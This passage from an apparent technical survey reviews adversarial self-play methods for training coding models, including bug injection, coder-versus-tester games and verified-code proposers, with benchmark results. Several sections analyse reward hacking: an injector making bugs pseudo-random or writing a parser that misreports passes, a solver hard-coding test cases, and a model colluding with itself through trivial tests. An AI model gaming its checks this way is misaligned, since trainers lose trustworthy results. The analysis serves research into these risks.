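The average peaks when the chance is about 26%, whatever the value of a. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 20%, which makes little difference because the curve is nearly flat there.

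Absolute Zero's proposer has the same target because, for valid tasks, the new reward equals Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. The two therefore rank valid tasks identically, and the penalty for unsolved bugs doesn't change that ranking, though it looks stricter. However, an invalid task now scores only 0.2 points less than a valid bug that nobody repairs, compared with a full point less in Absolute Zero.

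Basing the injector's reward on the solve rate made little difference. Wei and colleagues trained another version in which the injector earned 1 point for any bug that passed the checks and lost 1 point for any other. They describe the advantage of the full reward as "largely negligible". They attribute this to the noise in a solve rate measured from eight attempts, and to how little the injector can learn from a single number about what makes a bug hard. Similarly, in the experiments on Absolute Zero, valid tasks mattered much more than the proposer's reward for difficulty.

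### Results on real issues

Wei and colleagues started with a version of Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model, that had not yet gone through its own reinforcement learning. They trained it for 150 steps on 512 graphics processors, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues from real Python projects, and on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which are meant to be harder. In both, the model reads a written description of an issue and has one attempt at fixing it.

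The share of issues resolved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 52 and 57 more issues. Wei and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 2 points for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, so the larger gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The model had trained only on tasks specified by tests, so its skill carried over to issues described in words.

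For comparison, they also trained the same model in the usual way, giving it human-written issue descriptions, tests and the commands to run them. The settings and software environments were the same. The self-play version scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's own tasks provide a richer signal than human-made ones.

Two other differences could explain part of the lead. First, self-play can keep producing new bugs from the same project, while the supply of human issues is fixed. Second, the hidden tests of human-made tasks often reject correct fixes, as the audit of SWE-Gym showed, while the self-play solver can see the tests it has to satisfy, including details such as a required function name. The comparison therefore does not show that training on a planted bug is more useful than training on a well-specified human issue.

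### How far to trust the benchmarks

Both benchmarks have turned out to be less reliable than they seemed when Wei and colleagues used them. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so a correct fix without that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. Including tasks with a few other faults, about 82 were flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

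Models may also have read the issues and their fixes in training, since both are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* benchmark page "Flawed". OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorised solutions in SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

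These faults make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing the same model before and after training, because a test that rejects correct fixes usually lowers both scores. Memorisation could matter more, since training might help a model use fixes it has already seen. Self-play probably did not show the model any benchmark fixes, because the main training used projects outside the two benchmarks. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro, where memorised solutions seem rarer, also suggests that memorisation is not the main reason for the improvement. Small differences between training methods are much less certain.

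### Which parts of the game helped

Wei and colleagues also trained versions of the model with parts of the game removed. One version trained only on repairing bugs from earlier self-play runs, after the researchers removed duplicates and bugs that no attempt had solved. It did worse than full self-play. Another version trained only on injecting bugs, and it became worse at fixing issues.

The researchers argue that planting bugs is useful practice because the injector has to understand the project, find its tests and break it in a meaningful way. But the version that only repaired bugs also lost the supply of new bugs from the current model. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to keep generating new bugs while training the model only on repairs. When Zhao and colleagues did something similar with Absolute Zero, most of the improvement remained, so the supply of new bugs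 may matter more than practice in planting them.

The instructions for planting bugs also affected how much the model improved. It improved least when the prompt was simply to plant bugs, and the injector tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`. It improved more when the instructions were to delete substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable. The solver then has to work out from the rest of the project what the missing code did.

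The best version chose at random between deleting code and undoing past changes. To undo changes, the injector searches the project's history for fixes and improvements, reverts some of them, and makes only the edits needed for the old code to run with the new. This brings back mistakes that real programmers once made, so the bugs are more varied and realistic. The results suggest that choosing the right kind of bug helped more than rewarding the injector for bugs of the right difficulty.

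### How the injector could win without teaching

In chess, more self-play generally brings a player closer to perfect play, but Wei and colleagues argue that perfect play in their game would be useless for training. A sufficiently capable injector could hold the solve rate at the value that earns it the most reward, no matter what the solver learned.

The simplest method uses a random number. The injector changes a function so that it gives the right answer in 26% of runs and an error in the rest, then makes the whole project's code so confusing that the solver cannot find the change. The solver's best option is to leave the code alone and hope that the tests pass. A rule against random behaviour would not prevent this, because the function could compute its "random" number from the text of the code. The same code would then always give the same result, but different repairs would pass or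 fail as if by chance.

Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files, so the injector cannot put the trick in the tests. But the injector also writes the test script and the parser, and a parser that sometimes reports a pass as a failure would have the same effect. The consistency checks run the script and parser but do not establish that they report results correctly.

A less capable injector could settle on one narrow kind of difficulty. Suppose the solver can repair a certain type of bug 76% of the time. Putting five independent bugs of this type in one task lowers the solve rate to about 25%, since 0.76^5 ≈ 0.25. As the solver improves, the injector only has to add more such bugs. Wei and colleagues call this a "tunnel-vision" strategy. Similarly, the proposer in the Lean experiments drifted toward making theorems harder by adding clutter.

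The researchers present these strategies as theoretical possibilities. They recommend grounding the injector in large and varied collections of real code and keeping it close to its original instructions. That limits how much self-play can contribute, which fits poorly with their hope that such training will lead to superintelligent software agents. If the injector must stay close to its original instructions, further progress depends on new projects and better instructions from outside self-play.

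### Drifting away from real bugs

The consistency checks show that a bug breaks something, but not that anyone would make such a mistake. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that bugs made by deletion are less natural than those in public projects. A later paper, *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), shows how this can become a problem. In its experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters planted and repaired bugs in solutions to 900 programming exercises. The injector could edit the code in any way, and its reward was highest when the solver's success rate fell in a middle range.

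During self-play, the injector's bugs became harder for a fixed version of the solver to repair, and the solver became better at repairing bugs from a fixed version of the injector. But on bugs from outside self-play, the solver improved at first and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

To prevent this, Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs. Some came from people who deliberately introduced mistakes, some from people editing a model's faulty program, and the rest from two models' failed attempts at the exercises. During training, the solver sometimes received a reference bug instead of one from the injector. The injector earned extra reward when its edit resembled the reference edits, as measured by a model that turns code into lists of numbers for comparison.

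On 127 held-out exercises, this "anchored" version repaired 7.0 percentage points more bugs on average than ordinary self-play. The repair rate doubled on bugs written by models, a gain of 11 points, and rose 3.4 points on bugs that people had written or edited. The reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs and were as numerous as the training exercises. The results are good evidence that realistic examples help, but they do not show that a handful would be enough.

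Self-play SWE-RL may be less vulnerable to this drift because its prompts limit the injector to deleting code and undoing past changes. Its scores on real issues rose steadily over 150 steps. A longer run could still turn out differently, especially if the injector learned to follow the wording of its instructions but not their intent.

### Tests as the only specification

The solver in Self-play SWE-RL sees the tests that will decide its reward, so it could easily cheat. For example, it could add a line to the sports project that returns 3 whenever the list is `[5, 5, 3]`, without removing duplicates from any other list. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they list it as a risk and suggest keeping some tests hidden. Hidden tests would catch the special case, but the solver could again fail unfairly if they required something that the visible tests did not.

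Even genuine repairs cover only part of software engineering. Wei and colleagues point out that unit tests cannot fully evaluate months of work on a large system, and they suggest that higher-level goals might replace them. Another option is to have a model judge the work. *Code Wars Adversarial Self Play for Evolving Software Validation Tools* (2026) describes a proof of concept with an attacker that writes flawed code, a defender that looks for the flaws, and a judge.

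### When the solver never succeeds

Wei and colleagues could not extend their training because it became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish. They suspect several causes, including poorly chosen settings, the length of the tasks and self-play itself, but have not isolated one. They also tried training on only the 23 projects drawn from the benchmarks, using code from before the test issues. This did no better than training on a larger set of other projects, probably because 23 offered too little variety.

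A smaller version by other researchers improved much less. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) implemented Self-play SWE-RL themselves with a different model, starting from 101 source issues. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same model. Because the model, scale and training data all differed from the original, this is little evidence of whether the original result would hold up in a full replication, but it suggests that the method does not automatically bring large gains.

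Liang and colleagues found a likely reason in a preliminary experiment with 63 planted bugs. With four attempts at each, the solver always failed on 47 bugs and always succeeded on 3. Only the other 13, where results were mixed, provided a training signal for GRPO. Eight attempts would have produced mixed results on more bugs, but would have taken twice the compute.

A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 bugs at least once in four attempts, so *SWE-growth* adds such a model as a teacher. If the solver always fails and the teacher succeeds in at least half of its attempts, the solver trains on the teacher's successful repairs. The solver then tries again, and GRPO trains it on the bugs it now sometimes repairs, but less often than the teacher does. The injector earns a reward when its bug is suitable for either kind of training.

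| Training | SWE-Bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play SWE-RL, as reimplemented | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| The same, with teacher demonstrations | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| Teacher demonstrations without self-play | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| *SWE-growth* | 31.7% | 17.2% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, *SWE-growth* scored only 0.9 points higher than training on the teacher's demonstrations alone, although that training used more than 6,500 examples. The case for self-play is stronger on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks not used in training, where *SWE-growth* raised the score by 6.2 points and training on the demonstrations alone lowered it.

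Wei and colleagues wanted a model to improve without human-made tasks or a better model to imitate, but *SWE-growth* uses a teacher. That teacher scored 38.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, well above the solver's score even after training. A developer working on the strongest model available would need a teacher that is better at some tasks, even if it is weaker overall.

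## A coder against a tester: Code-A1

The solver in Self-play SWE-RL always starts from code known to have a bug, but when a model writes a program from a description, nobody knows in advance whether the program has a bug or where it might be. In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues address this problem by training two language models against each other, a coder that writes programs and a tester that reads each program and then writes tests against it. Every task comes with a reference solution.

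### One model or two

A single model could play both roles, but Wang and colleagues see a dilemma. A model that writes tests without seeing the program writes generic ones. Seeing the program lets it aim tests at particular faults, but they argue that this also lets it collude with itself. It can write a trivial test, such as "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2", that its own faulty program passes, and the reward it earns as coder makes up for the reward it loses as tester.

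*Code-A1* argues that a single model could collude with itself if it wrote tests after reading its own programs, but it reports no run in which a model did both. In support, it cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues of models that tamper with their rewards. The single-model experiment in *Code-A1* hides the programs from the model whenever it writes tests, so this collusion could not occur there.

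The argument also has a gap. Code-A1 uses GRPO, a training method that compares each set of tests with other sets written for the same prompt. A trivial set therefore gets a lower advantage than a harder one, whatever reward the model gets as coder. Collusion could still develop indirectly, for instance, if the model learned to put comments in its programs that led to easy tests. Using separate models doesn't rule that out, since the tester still reads what the coder writes.

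### One training step

Both models start from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The tester first gets some ordinary fine-tuning, so that it writes tests in the right format. The two then train together on 9,688 difficult Python exercises for 111 steps. For each exercise, a step goes as follows:

1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. For each program, the tester reads the exercise and the program and writes eight suites of five tests. That makes 64 suites, or 320 tests.
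3. The system runs every test input on the reference solution. It discards tests that cause an error or repeat another test in the suite.
4. Each program runs against its own new tests and against old tests that earlier programs failed.
5. Both models receive their rewards, and GRPO updates them.

The tester must predict the output for each input. If the prediction is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test. For example, if the tester writes "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 5", the system changes the 5 to a 3. The corrected test exposes the sorting fault, but it still counts as invalid when the system calculates the tester's reward.

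This correction protects the coder from wrong and impossible tests, provided that the reference solution is right and each input has only one right output. The exercise threeSum doesn't meet the second condition, because it doesn't specify the order of the triplets. The tests compare a program's answer with one particular list, so a correct program that returns the same triplets in another order fails. The system also doesn't check whether the exercise allows the tester's input. For example, a list like `[4, 4]` has no second-largest distinct number, but if the reference solution returns something for it, a correct program can fail for returning something else.

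The old tests come from the Mistake Book, a replay buffer that Wang and colleagues designed to prevent forgetting. For each exercise, it stores the tests that programs have failed, with a count for each test. A failure raises the count by one and a pass lowers it by one, and the system deletes the test when its count reaches zero. The buffer is empty during the first pass through the exercises, so it affects training only from step 38.

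### The two rewards

Let h be the share of old tests that a program passes and n the share of new tests. The coder's reward is the average of the two:

coder's reward = (h + n) / 2

The tester's reward combines validity v, the share of its tests that are valid, with a measure of how much harder the new tests are than the old ones. The weight α determines how much validity counts:

tester's reward = α × v + (1 − α) × (h − n + 1) / 2

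Suppose a program passes 80% of the old tests and 50% of the new ones, 80% of the new tests are valid, and α is 0.5. The coder's reward is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65. The difficulty part of the tester's reward is (0.8 − 0.5 + 1) / 2, which is also 0.65. The tester's total reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.725. If an exercise has no old tests yet, the coder's reward is the pass rate on the new tests, and the difficulty part is 1 minus that rate.

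The game is not zero-sum, because validity affects only the tester's reward and a higher h raises both rewards. GRPO compares the eight suites written for one program, and h is the same for all eight, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Wang and colleagues present the comparison between h and n as a signal that pushes the tester towards harder tests, but its only remaining effect is the division by two, which halves the reward for breaking a program once old tests exist. The next table shows how much one test in a suite of five adds to the tester's reward, excluding the part that is the same for every suite.

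| Test of the faulty sorting program | No old tests | With old tests |
|---|---|---|
| `[5, 5, 3]` gives 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| `[5, 5, 3]` gives 5 (corrected to 3) | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The useful test scores highest in both columns. An input that breaks the code but comes with the wrong expected output scores the same early on as a valid test that doesn't break the code, and half as much later.

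A weight α of 0.5 worked best for both models among the values that Wang and colleagues tried. With α at 0, the tester earned no reward for predicting outputs correctly, and training became unstable. With α at 1, it earned no reward for breaking programs and settled on trivial tests.

### Small margins

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with two other ways of training the coder. One used the tests supplied with the exercises. The other was self-play with a single model that wrote tests without access to the programs. The table gives the percentage of correct programs, averaged over 32 attempts per task, on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, a collection of tasks that require calls to many different functions.

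| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Supplied tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play with one model | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 has the best average at every size, but its lead over training on the supplied tests is only 0.72, 1.01 and 0.35 points. At 7 billion parameters, it leads self-play on HumanEval+ by half a point, which is less than one of the 164 exercises. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance could explain the smallest differences. Code-A1's first place at all three sizes is some evidence of a real advantage. Still, any of the three methods gives most of the improvement over the untrained model, and Code-A1 has to train a second model to get the rest.

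The Code-A1 paper describes the supplied tests as human-annotated, but the exercises come from KodCode, which its developers call a synthetic dataset. These results may therefore be weak evidence of how Code-A1 compares with carefully handwritten tests.

The tester improved too. Wang and colleagues scored it by multiplying the percentage of its tests that were valid by the mutation score, the percentage of deliberately damaged programs that the tests catch. At 7 billion parameters, this score rose from 14.72 to 19.74, but single-model self-play scored nearly as high, at 19.52. Even after training, only 37% of the tester's tests were valid, so without a reference solution to correct or discard the others, most of its tests would be misleading.

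### What reading the program adds

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using the smallest model, to find out which ones matter. The table also includes single-model self-play for comparison.

| Version | Correct programs | Combined test score |
|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Tester supplies inputs only | 56.59 | 2.43 |
| No Mistake Book | 55.78 | 6.99 |
| Tester cannot see the program | 55.00 | 5.59 |
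| Self-play with one model, which cannot see the program | 55.88 | 6.76 |

Hiding the program from the tester harmed the coder most. With the program hidden, two separate models did slightly worse than one model playing both roles. Separation therefore seems to bring no benefit of its own, and its value depends on whether a single model would collude if it could read its programs. Code-A1 lacks the experiment needed to settle this, in which one model plays both roles and can read its programs.

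Removing the Mistake Book lowered the coder's score by 1.17 points and hardly affected the tester, which fits the Mistake Book's purpose. The effect varied by benchmark, though, with the score on HumanEval+ falling by three points and the score on MBPP+ rising slightly.

Asking the tester only for inputs barely affected the coder, because the reference solution supplies the outputs anyway. But the tester then got much worse at writing complete tests, which it would need to do for a task without a reference solution.

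In another experiment, the trained tester wrote a fixed set of tests for ordinary reinforcement learning. A new coder trained on these tests reached 56.75%, 0.2 points below full Code-A1. So once a good tester exists, its tests are nearly as useful even if they stop adapting to the coder. Self-play may matter here mainly as a way to produce a good tester.

The trained tester can also help choose among finished programs. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the coder wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and the system chose the one that passed the most generated tests. This raised the trained coder's score from 66.15% to 67.81%. An untrained tester raised it to 67.45%, so here too most of the benefit did not depend on adversarial training.

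Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be used only where every task has a reference solution. They suggest that agreement among several programs might replace the reference solution. Their experiments cover only short Python functions, and their test format cannot handle programs that keep state between calls.

### CURE: tests without a reference solution

A year earlier, a different team had trained a single model in both roles without reference solutions. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the method CURE. Each training task comes with some trusted tests. The model writes 16 programs and, without seeing them, 16 tests. The system then runs every program on every test.

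The coder's reward is the number of trusted tests its program passes. The model's own tests don't affect this reward, so writing easy tests cannot raise it. This removes the motive for the collusion that worried the Code-A1 team.

To score a new test, CURE counts a program as correct if it passes all the trusted tests, and as wrong otherwise. If every correct program passes the new test, the tester earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails it, the tester loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

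Take eight programs for the second-largest number, two correct and six with the sorting fault, and suppose that the trusted tests identify them properly.

| New test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Tester's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[5, 5, 3]` gives 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| `[5, 5, 3]` gives 5 (wrong) | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Impossible test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

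CURE's rule separates the useful test from the wrong one without a reference solution, but it gives no reward for finding a bug that the trusted tests miss in every program. If the trusted tests contain no list with a repeated maximum, for example, all eight programs count as correct and every new test earns zero, including the one that would expose the fault. Code-A1 would give that test a high reward, because its reference solution returns the right answer even for inputs that the trusted tests don't cover.

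The CURE rule comes from an analysis of how to select a program by counting the generated tests it passes. Let p be the chance that a generated test is correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Define

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is above zero, a correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than a wrong one, given enough tests. μ can be above zero even when most tests are wrong. In one experiment, a was 36.5% and b was 9.1% after training with the CURE reward. With those values, μ would still be about 0.13 if only 30% of the tests were correct. Wrong tests have little effect here because wrong programs rarely give the wrong answers that those tests expect.

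The proof assumes that the tests are independent, but one model's mistakes often aren't. A model that overlooks the word "distinct" can repeatedly write both the sorting program and the incorrect test "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 5". The wrong programs then pass the wrong tests, b rises, and μ can fall below zero. If it does, generating more tests makes the wrong program more likely to win.

The researchers trained general models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 4,500 contest problems. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 points and the share of correct programs by 5.3. Using 16 generated tests to choose among 16 programs worked 9.0 points better than before training. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, the share of the larger model's tests that were correct rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, but the share of its programs only from 7.3% to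 12.1%. A model can learn to write correct tests for problems it usually cannot solve, because finding the answer for one small input is often easier than writing a program that works for all inputs.

A simpler scheme, which rewarded the tester whenever all correct programs passed, produced weaker tests. Wrong programs then passed 42.2% of the correct tests instead of 36.5%.

In *Code-A1*, Wang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter coder beats CURE's 14-billion-parameter model, by 70.72% to 68.05%. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because Code-A1 started from a model specialised in code that already scored 68.35% before this training.

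### ATGen: looking for subtler bugs

CURE and Code-A1 train both a coder and a tester. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the tester, against faulty programs from a fixed model, GPT-4o-mini. The tester reads a problem and a faulty program and writes one test. It earns one reward if the reference solution confirms the test's predicted output, another if the faulty program also fails the test, and a third for following the required format.

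To make the bugs harder, the system prompts GPT-4o-mini for ordinary solutions to the same problem and looks for one that passes the tester's latest test but fails the full set of human-written tests. If the tester writes "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 3", for example, a program that removes only adjacent duplicates passes that test but is still wrong, so it could become the tester's next target. The bugs get harder because the system filters the solutions this way. GPT-4o-mini neither learns nor tries to deceive anyone, though Li and colleagues describe it as an adversary that crafts ever harder bugs.

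Code-A1 reports the attack rate, which is the share of 911 faulty programs that the tester broke with a correct test. The table gives results for a tester with 7 billion parameters.

| Tester | Attack rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.37% |
| Trained on a fixed set of faulty programs | 34.02% |
| Trained with a harder program in place of every original | 34.57% |
| Trained with a harder program only where it broke the original | 36.99% |

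Reinforcement learning on fixed bugs accounts for most of the improvement. The best adversarial version broke about 27 more programs than the version trained on fixed bugs, a modest gain that could partly be chance. Harder bugs made up only 23.7% of the programs, even with up to 30 attempts at finding one.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to write subtle bugs. Testers trained on these bugs reached attack rates of 30.73% and 32.71%, lower than the version without an adversary. Training on artificial bugs seems to have prepared the testers poorly for finding real ones. Choi and colleagues found a similar problem when self-play drifted away from human mistakes.

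The results also show why it is hard for a tester to write tests that are both correct and able to break programs. Unusual inputs expose more bugs, but their outputs are harder to predict. When the reward favoured inputs that break programs, 62.56% of the inputs did so, but only 44.67% of the predicted outputs were correct. When only complete, correct attacks earned a reward, 47.53% of the inputs broke the program and 67.72% of the outputs were correct. The attack rate was about 30% in both cases. If a reference solution is available when the tests are used, it can supply the outputs, and the tester only has to generate inputs.

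### How often models can refute a wrong program

Whether a coder learns from these games depends on how often the tester finds the bugs. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests models' ability to find bugs with REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs that people submitted to Codeforces contests. The model gets the problem and the wrong program and writes a script that prints an input. The attempt succeeds if the input obeys the problem's rules and the wrong program's output differs from the reference solution's.

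The best early-2025 models refuted fewer than one program in ten. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high effort, succeeded on 8.9% when given worked examples. When given the correct solution instead of examples, it succeeded on 9.3%, so seeing a correct program was usually not enough for it to find where the incorrect one fails. DeepSeek-R1 reached 8.6% when it could run code.

Sinha and colleagues contrast this with an estimate that o3-mini could solve about 48% of the same problems. They did not have it solve them. They calculated the estimate from contest ratings, using

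chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((p − r) / 400))

where p is the problem's rating and r the model's. A problem at the model's own level gives a chance of 50%, and one rated 400 points higher gives 9%.

The gap between 48% and 9% doesn't show that refuting programs is harder than writing them in general, because the researchers chose unusually well-hidden bugs. Half of the wrong programs had passed at least 17 contest tests, and the researchers gave priority to programs that had passed every official test until another contestant broke them. They also removed every program that a minute of random testing could break. ATGen's tester, a much smaller model than DeepSeek-R1, broke 37% of the programs in its own test set, which came from a model and weren't filtered this way.

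Random search helped on REFUTE when there was a reliable solution to compare outputs with. DeepSeek-V3 refuted 4.0% of the programs when it wrote both a random input generator and a slow but simple solution for the comparison. When the reference solution replaced its own, it refuted 15.1%. Across the models, most of the false counterexamples from this search came from errors in the simple solutions they wrote.

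REFUTE's scores are for models from early 2025, but the scores are still in circulation. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026), a mathematics paper, cites the same gap between solving and refuting. Newer models have done much better on a related task. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that attacks contest programs that passed a dataset's own tests but failed the official ones. The agent can run the program, calculate worst cases in Python and revise its attack after a failure. The table shows its success rate with different models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

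| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.83% | 23.76% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.40% | not reported |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 38.37% | 20.06% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash-Preview | 35.65% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.64% | 10.00% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with REFUTE's. CodeHacker also counts an attack as successful if the program crashes, runs out of memory or takes too long, whereas REFUTE includes only programs that failed by giving wrong answers. CodeHacker's targets, unlike REFUTE's, also did not have to survive a random search. Within CodeHacker, though, reasoning nearly tripled DeepSeek V3.2's success rate, while removing any single part of the agent lowered GPT-5-Mini's by less than five points. A tester trained to answer briefly may therefore miss many bugs that the same model could find with more time.

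Shi and colleagues added the successful attacks to the dataset's tests. On problems with only one correct output, the share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from 85.72% to 96.31%. The large rise is unsurprising because the agent had targeted programs that the old tests let through. The models' scores for writing programs changed much less under the stricter tests. DeepSeek V3.2's pass@1 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and the other models lost between 1.7 and 3.5 points.

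Before attacking anything, the agent writes one program to check whether inputs are legal and another to check whether outputs are correct. It then tries to fool both with illegal inputs and wrong answers, and repairs them whenever it succeeds. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of the problems, because the check itself was too hard. For example, a problem might require its input to be a network with a route that visits every point exactly once, and confirming that such a route exists can be as hard as solving a contest problem.

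## Proofs in place of tests: Propose, Solve, Verify

Code-A1 and similar systems check a program only on the inputs that the tester chooses, and they need a trusted program or trusted tests to supply the right outputs. Formal verification instead uses a specification, which states in logic what the program should do, and a proof that the program meets it on every input. The Haskell proofs in the inequivalence game, by contrast, compared two programs with each other.

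### Preconditions, postconditions and Verus

A formal specification of a function has a precondition, which defines the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which is a condition the output must meet. For a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list contains at least two different values. Arcuri and Yao checked postconditions on one output at a time, whereas a verifier accepts a program only if the postcondition holds for every permitted input.

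Verus is a verifier for programs in Rust, a widely used programming language. The specification looks roughly like this in Verus, where `requires` introduces the precondition and `ensures` the postcondition:

```rust
fn second_largest(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (r: i32)
    requires
        exists|i: int, j: int| 0 <= i < a.len() && 0 <= j < a.len()
            && a[i] != a[j],
    ensures
        exists|i: int| 0 <= i < a.len() && a[i] == r,
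        exists|i: int| 0 <= i < a.len() && a[i] > r,
        forall|i: int, j: int| 0 <= i < a.len() && 0 <= j < a.len()
            && a[i] > r && a[j] > r ==> a[i] == a[j],
```

The three conditions after `ensures` mean that the result is in the list, that some number is larger, and that all larger numbers are equal.

Verus translates the program and its specification into logical formulas that, in effect, describe a permitted input for which the program violates its postcondition. It then uses the solver z3 to check whether any of these formulas can be satisfied. If none can, no such input exists and Verus accepts the program. Verus rejects the faulty sorting program because `[5, 5, 3]` is such an input.

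A loop can run any number of times, so the programmer has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. In a function that finds the largest number in a list, the invariant could be that `max` is one of the numbers read so far and that none of them is larger. When the loop ends, every number has been read, so `max` is the largest in the list. A model that writes verified code therefore has to write the program and enough of the proof for z3 to complete the rest.

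A verifier is sound if every program it accepts meets the specification, and complete if it accepts every program that does. By Rice's theorem, no verifier for a general-purpose language can be both. Verus is designed to be sound, so it sometimes rejects correct programs, for example when an invariant is missing.

### One round of training

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, used Verus to train a coding model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. They started with a set of existing specifications and repeated the following steps:

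1. The solver writes ten solutions, each with code and proof, for every specification collected so far.
2. Verus accepts or rejects each solution.
3. The original model trains on the accepted solutions, with at most one per specification, and becomes the next solver.
4. The system labels each specification by its solve rate: "easy" from 80% up, "medium" from 20% to just under 80%, "hard" below 20%, and "impossible" if every attempt failed.
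5. The proposer reads twelve labelled specifications, three from each class, and writes a new one at a requested difficulty.
6. The system discards duplicates and malformed specifications and adds the rest to the collection.

Suppose the solver always succeeds at finding the largest number but finds the second-largest in only one of ten attempts. The proposer might receive the first task labelled "easy" and the second labelled "hard", and respond to a request for a hard problem by specifying the task of finding the third-largest number.

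Wilf and colleagues chose fine-tuning over GRPO because Verus is incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a correct program. GRPO would penalise such a program, while fine-tuning only leaves it out of the training data.

### A proposer with nothing at stake

The proposer's parameters never change, and it earns no reward whether the solver succeeds or fails, so it has no incentive to set impossible tasks or to collude by setting trivial ones. It adapts only because its prompt contains new examples and labels in each round. A quarter of the requests are for "impossible" problems, but an unsolved specification adds nothing to the training set and wastes only computing time.

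The game is adversarial only in that the proposer is asked for problems that the current solver will find difficult. Otherwise, the proposer is like a teacher who sets exercises at several levels. The drawback is that the proposer is not trained to judge difficulty. The solver's average success rate was 55% on problems requested as easy, 45% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones, and the three groups overlapped heavily.

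Similar systems for proving mathematical theorems do train the proposer. *STP* trains it on its earlier conjectures that the prover could only just prove. *GAR* (2025) trains the proposer and prover in competition and gives the proposer no reward when the prover never succeeds. *CompassPlay* (2026) calculates how training on a new task would change the solver's parameters and compares the direction of that change with the direction of the change that known useful tasks would cause. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and −1 when they are opposite. Such a reward might improve the proposer in Propose, Solve, Verify, but the proposer could also learn to exploit it.

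### The gain of 9.6 times

The researchers used three benchmarks. Dafny2Verus has 274 problems translated from Dafny, an older language for verified programs. The other two are verified versions of MBPP, with 78 problems, and HumanEval, with 85 functions. In the transfer setting, training started from the Dafny2Verus specifications, and the other two benchmarks were unseen tests. In the test-time training setting, training started from the specifications of the benchmark being tested, without their solutions.

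The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over five runs. "Seed problems only" means repeated fine-tuning on accepted solutions, without a proposer.

| Method | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 50 examples, no training | 24.06 | 6.48 | 7.24 |
| Transfer, seed problems only | – | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Transfer, with proposer | – | 25.25 | 16.18 |
| Test-time training, seed problems only | 34.46 | 3.83 | 5.56 |
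| Test-time training, with proposer | 65.63 | 36.78 | 19.07 |

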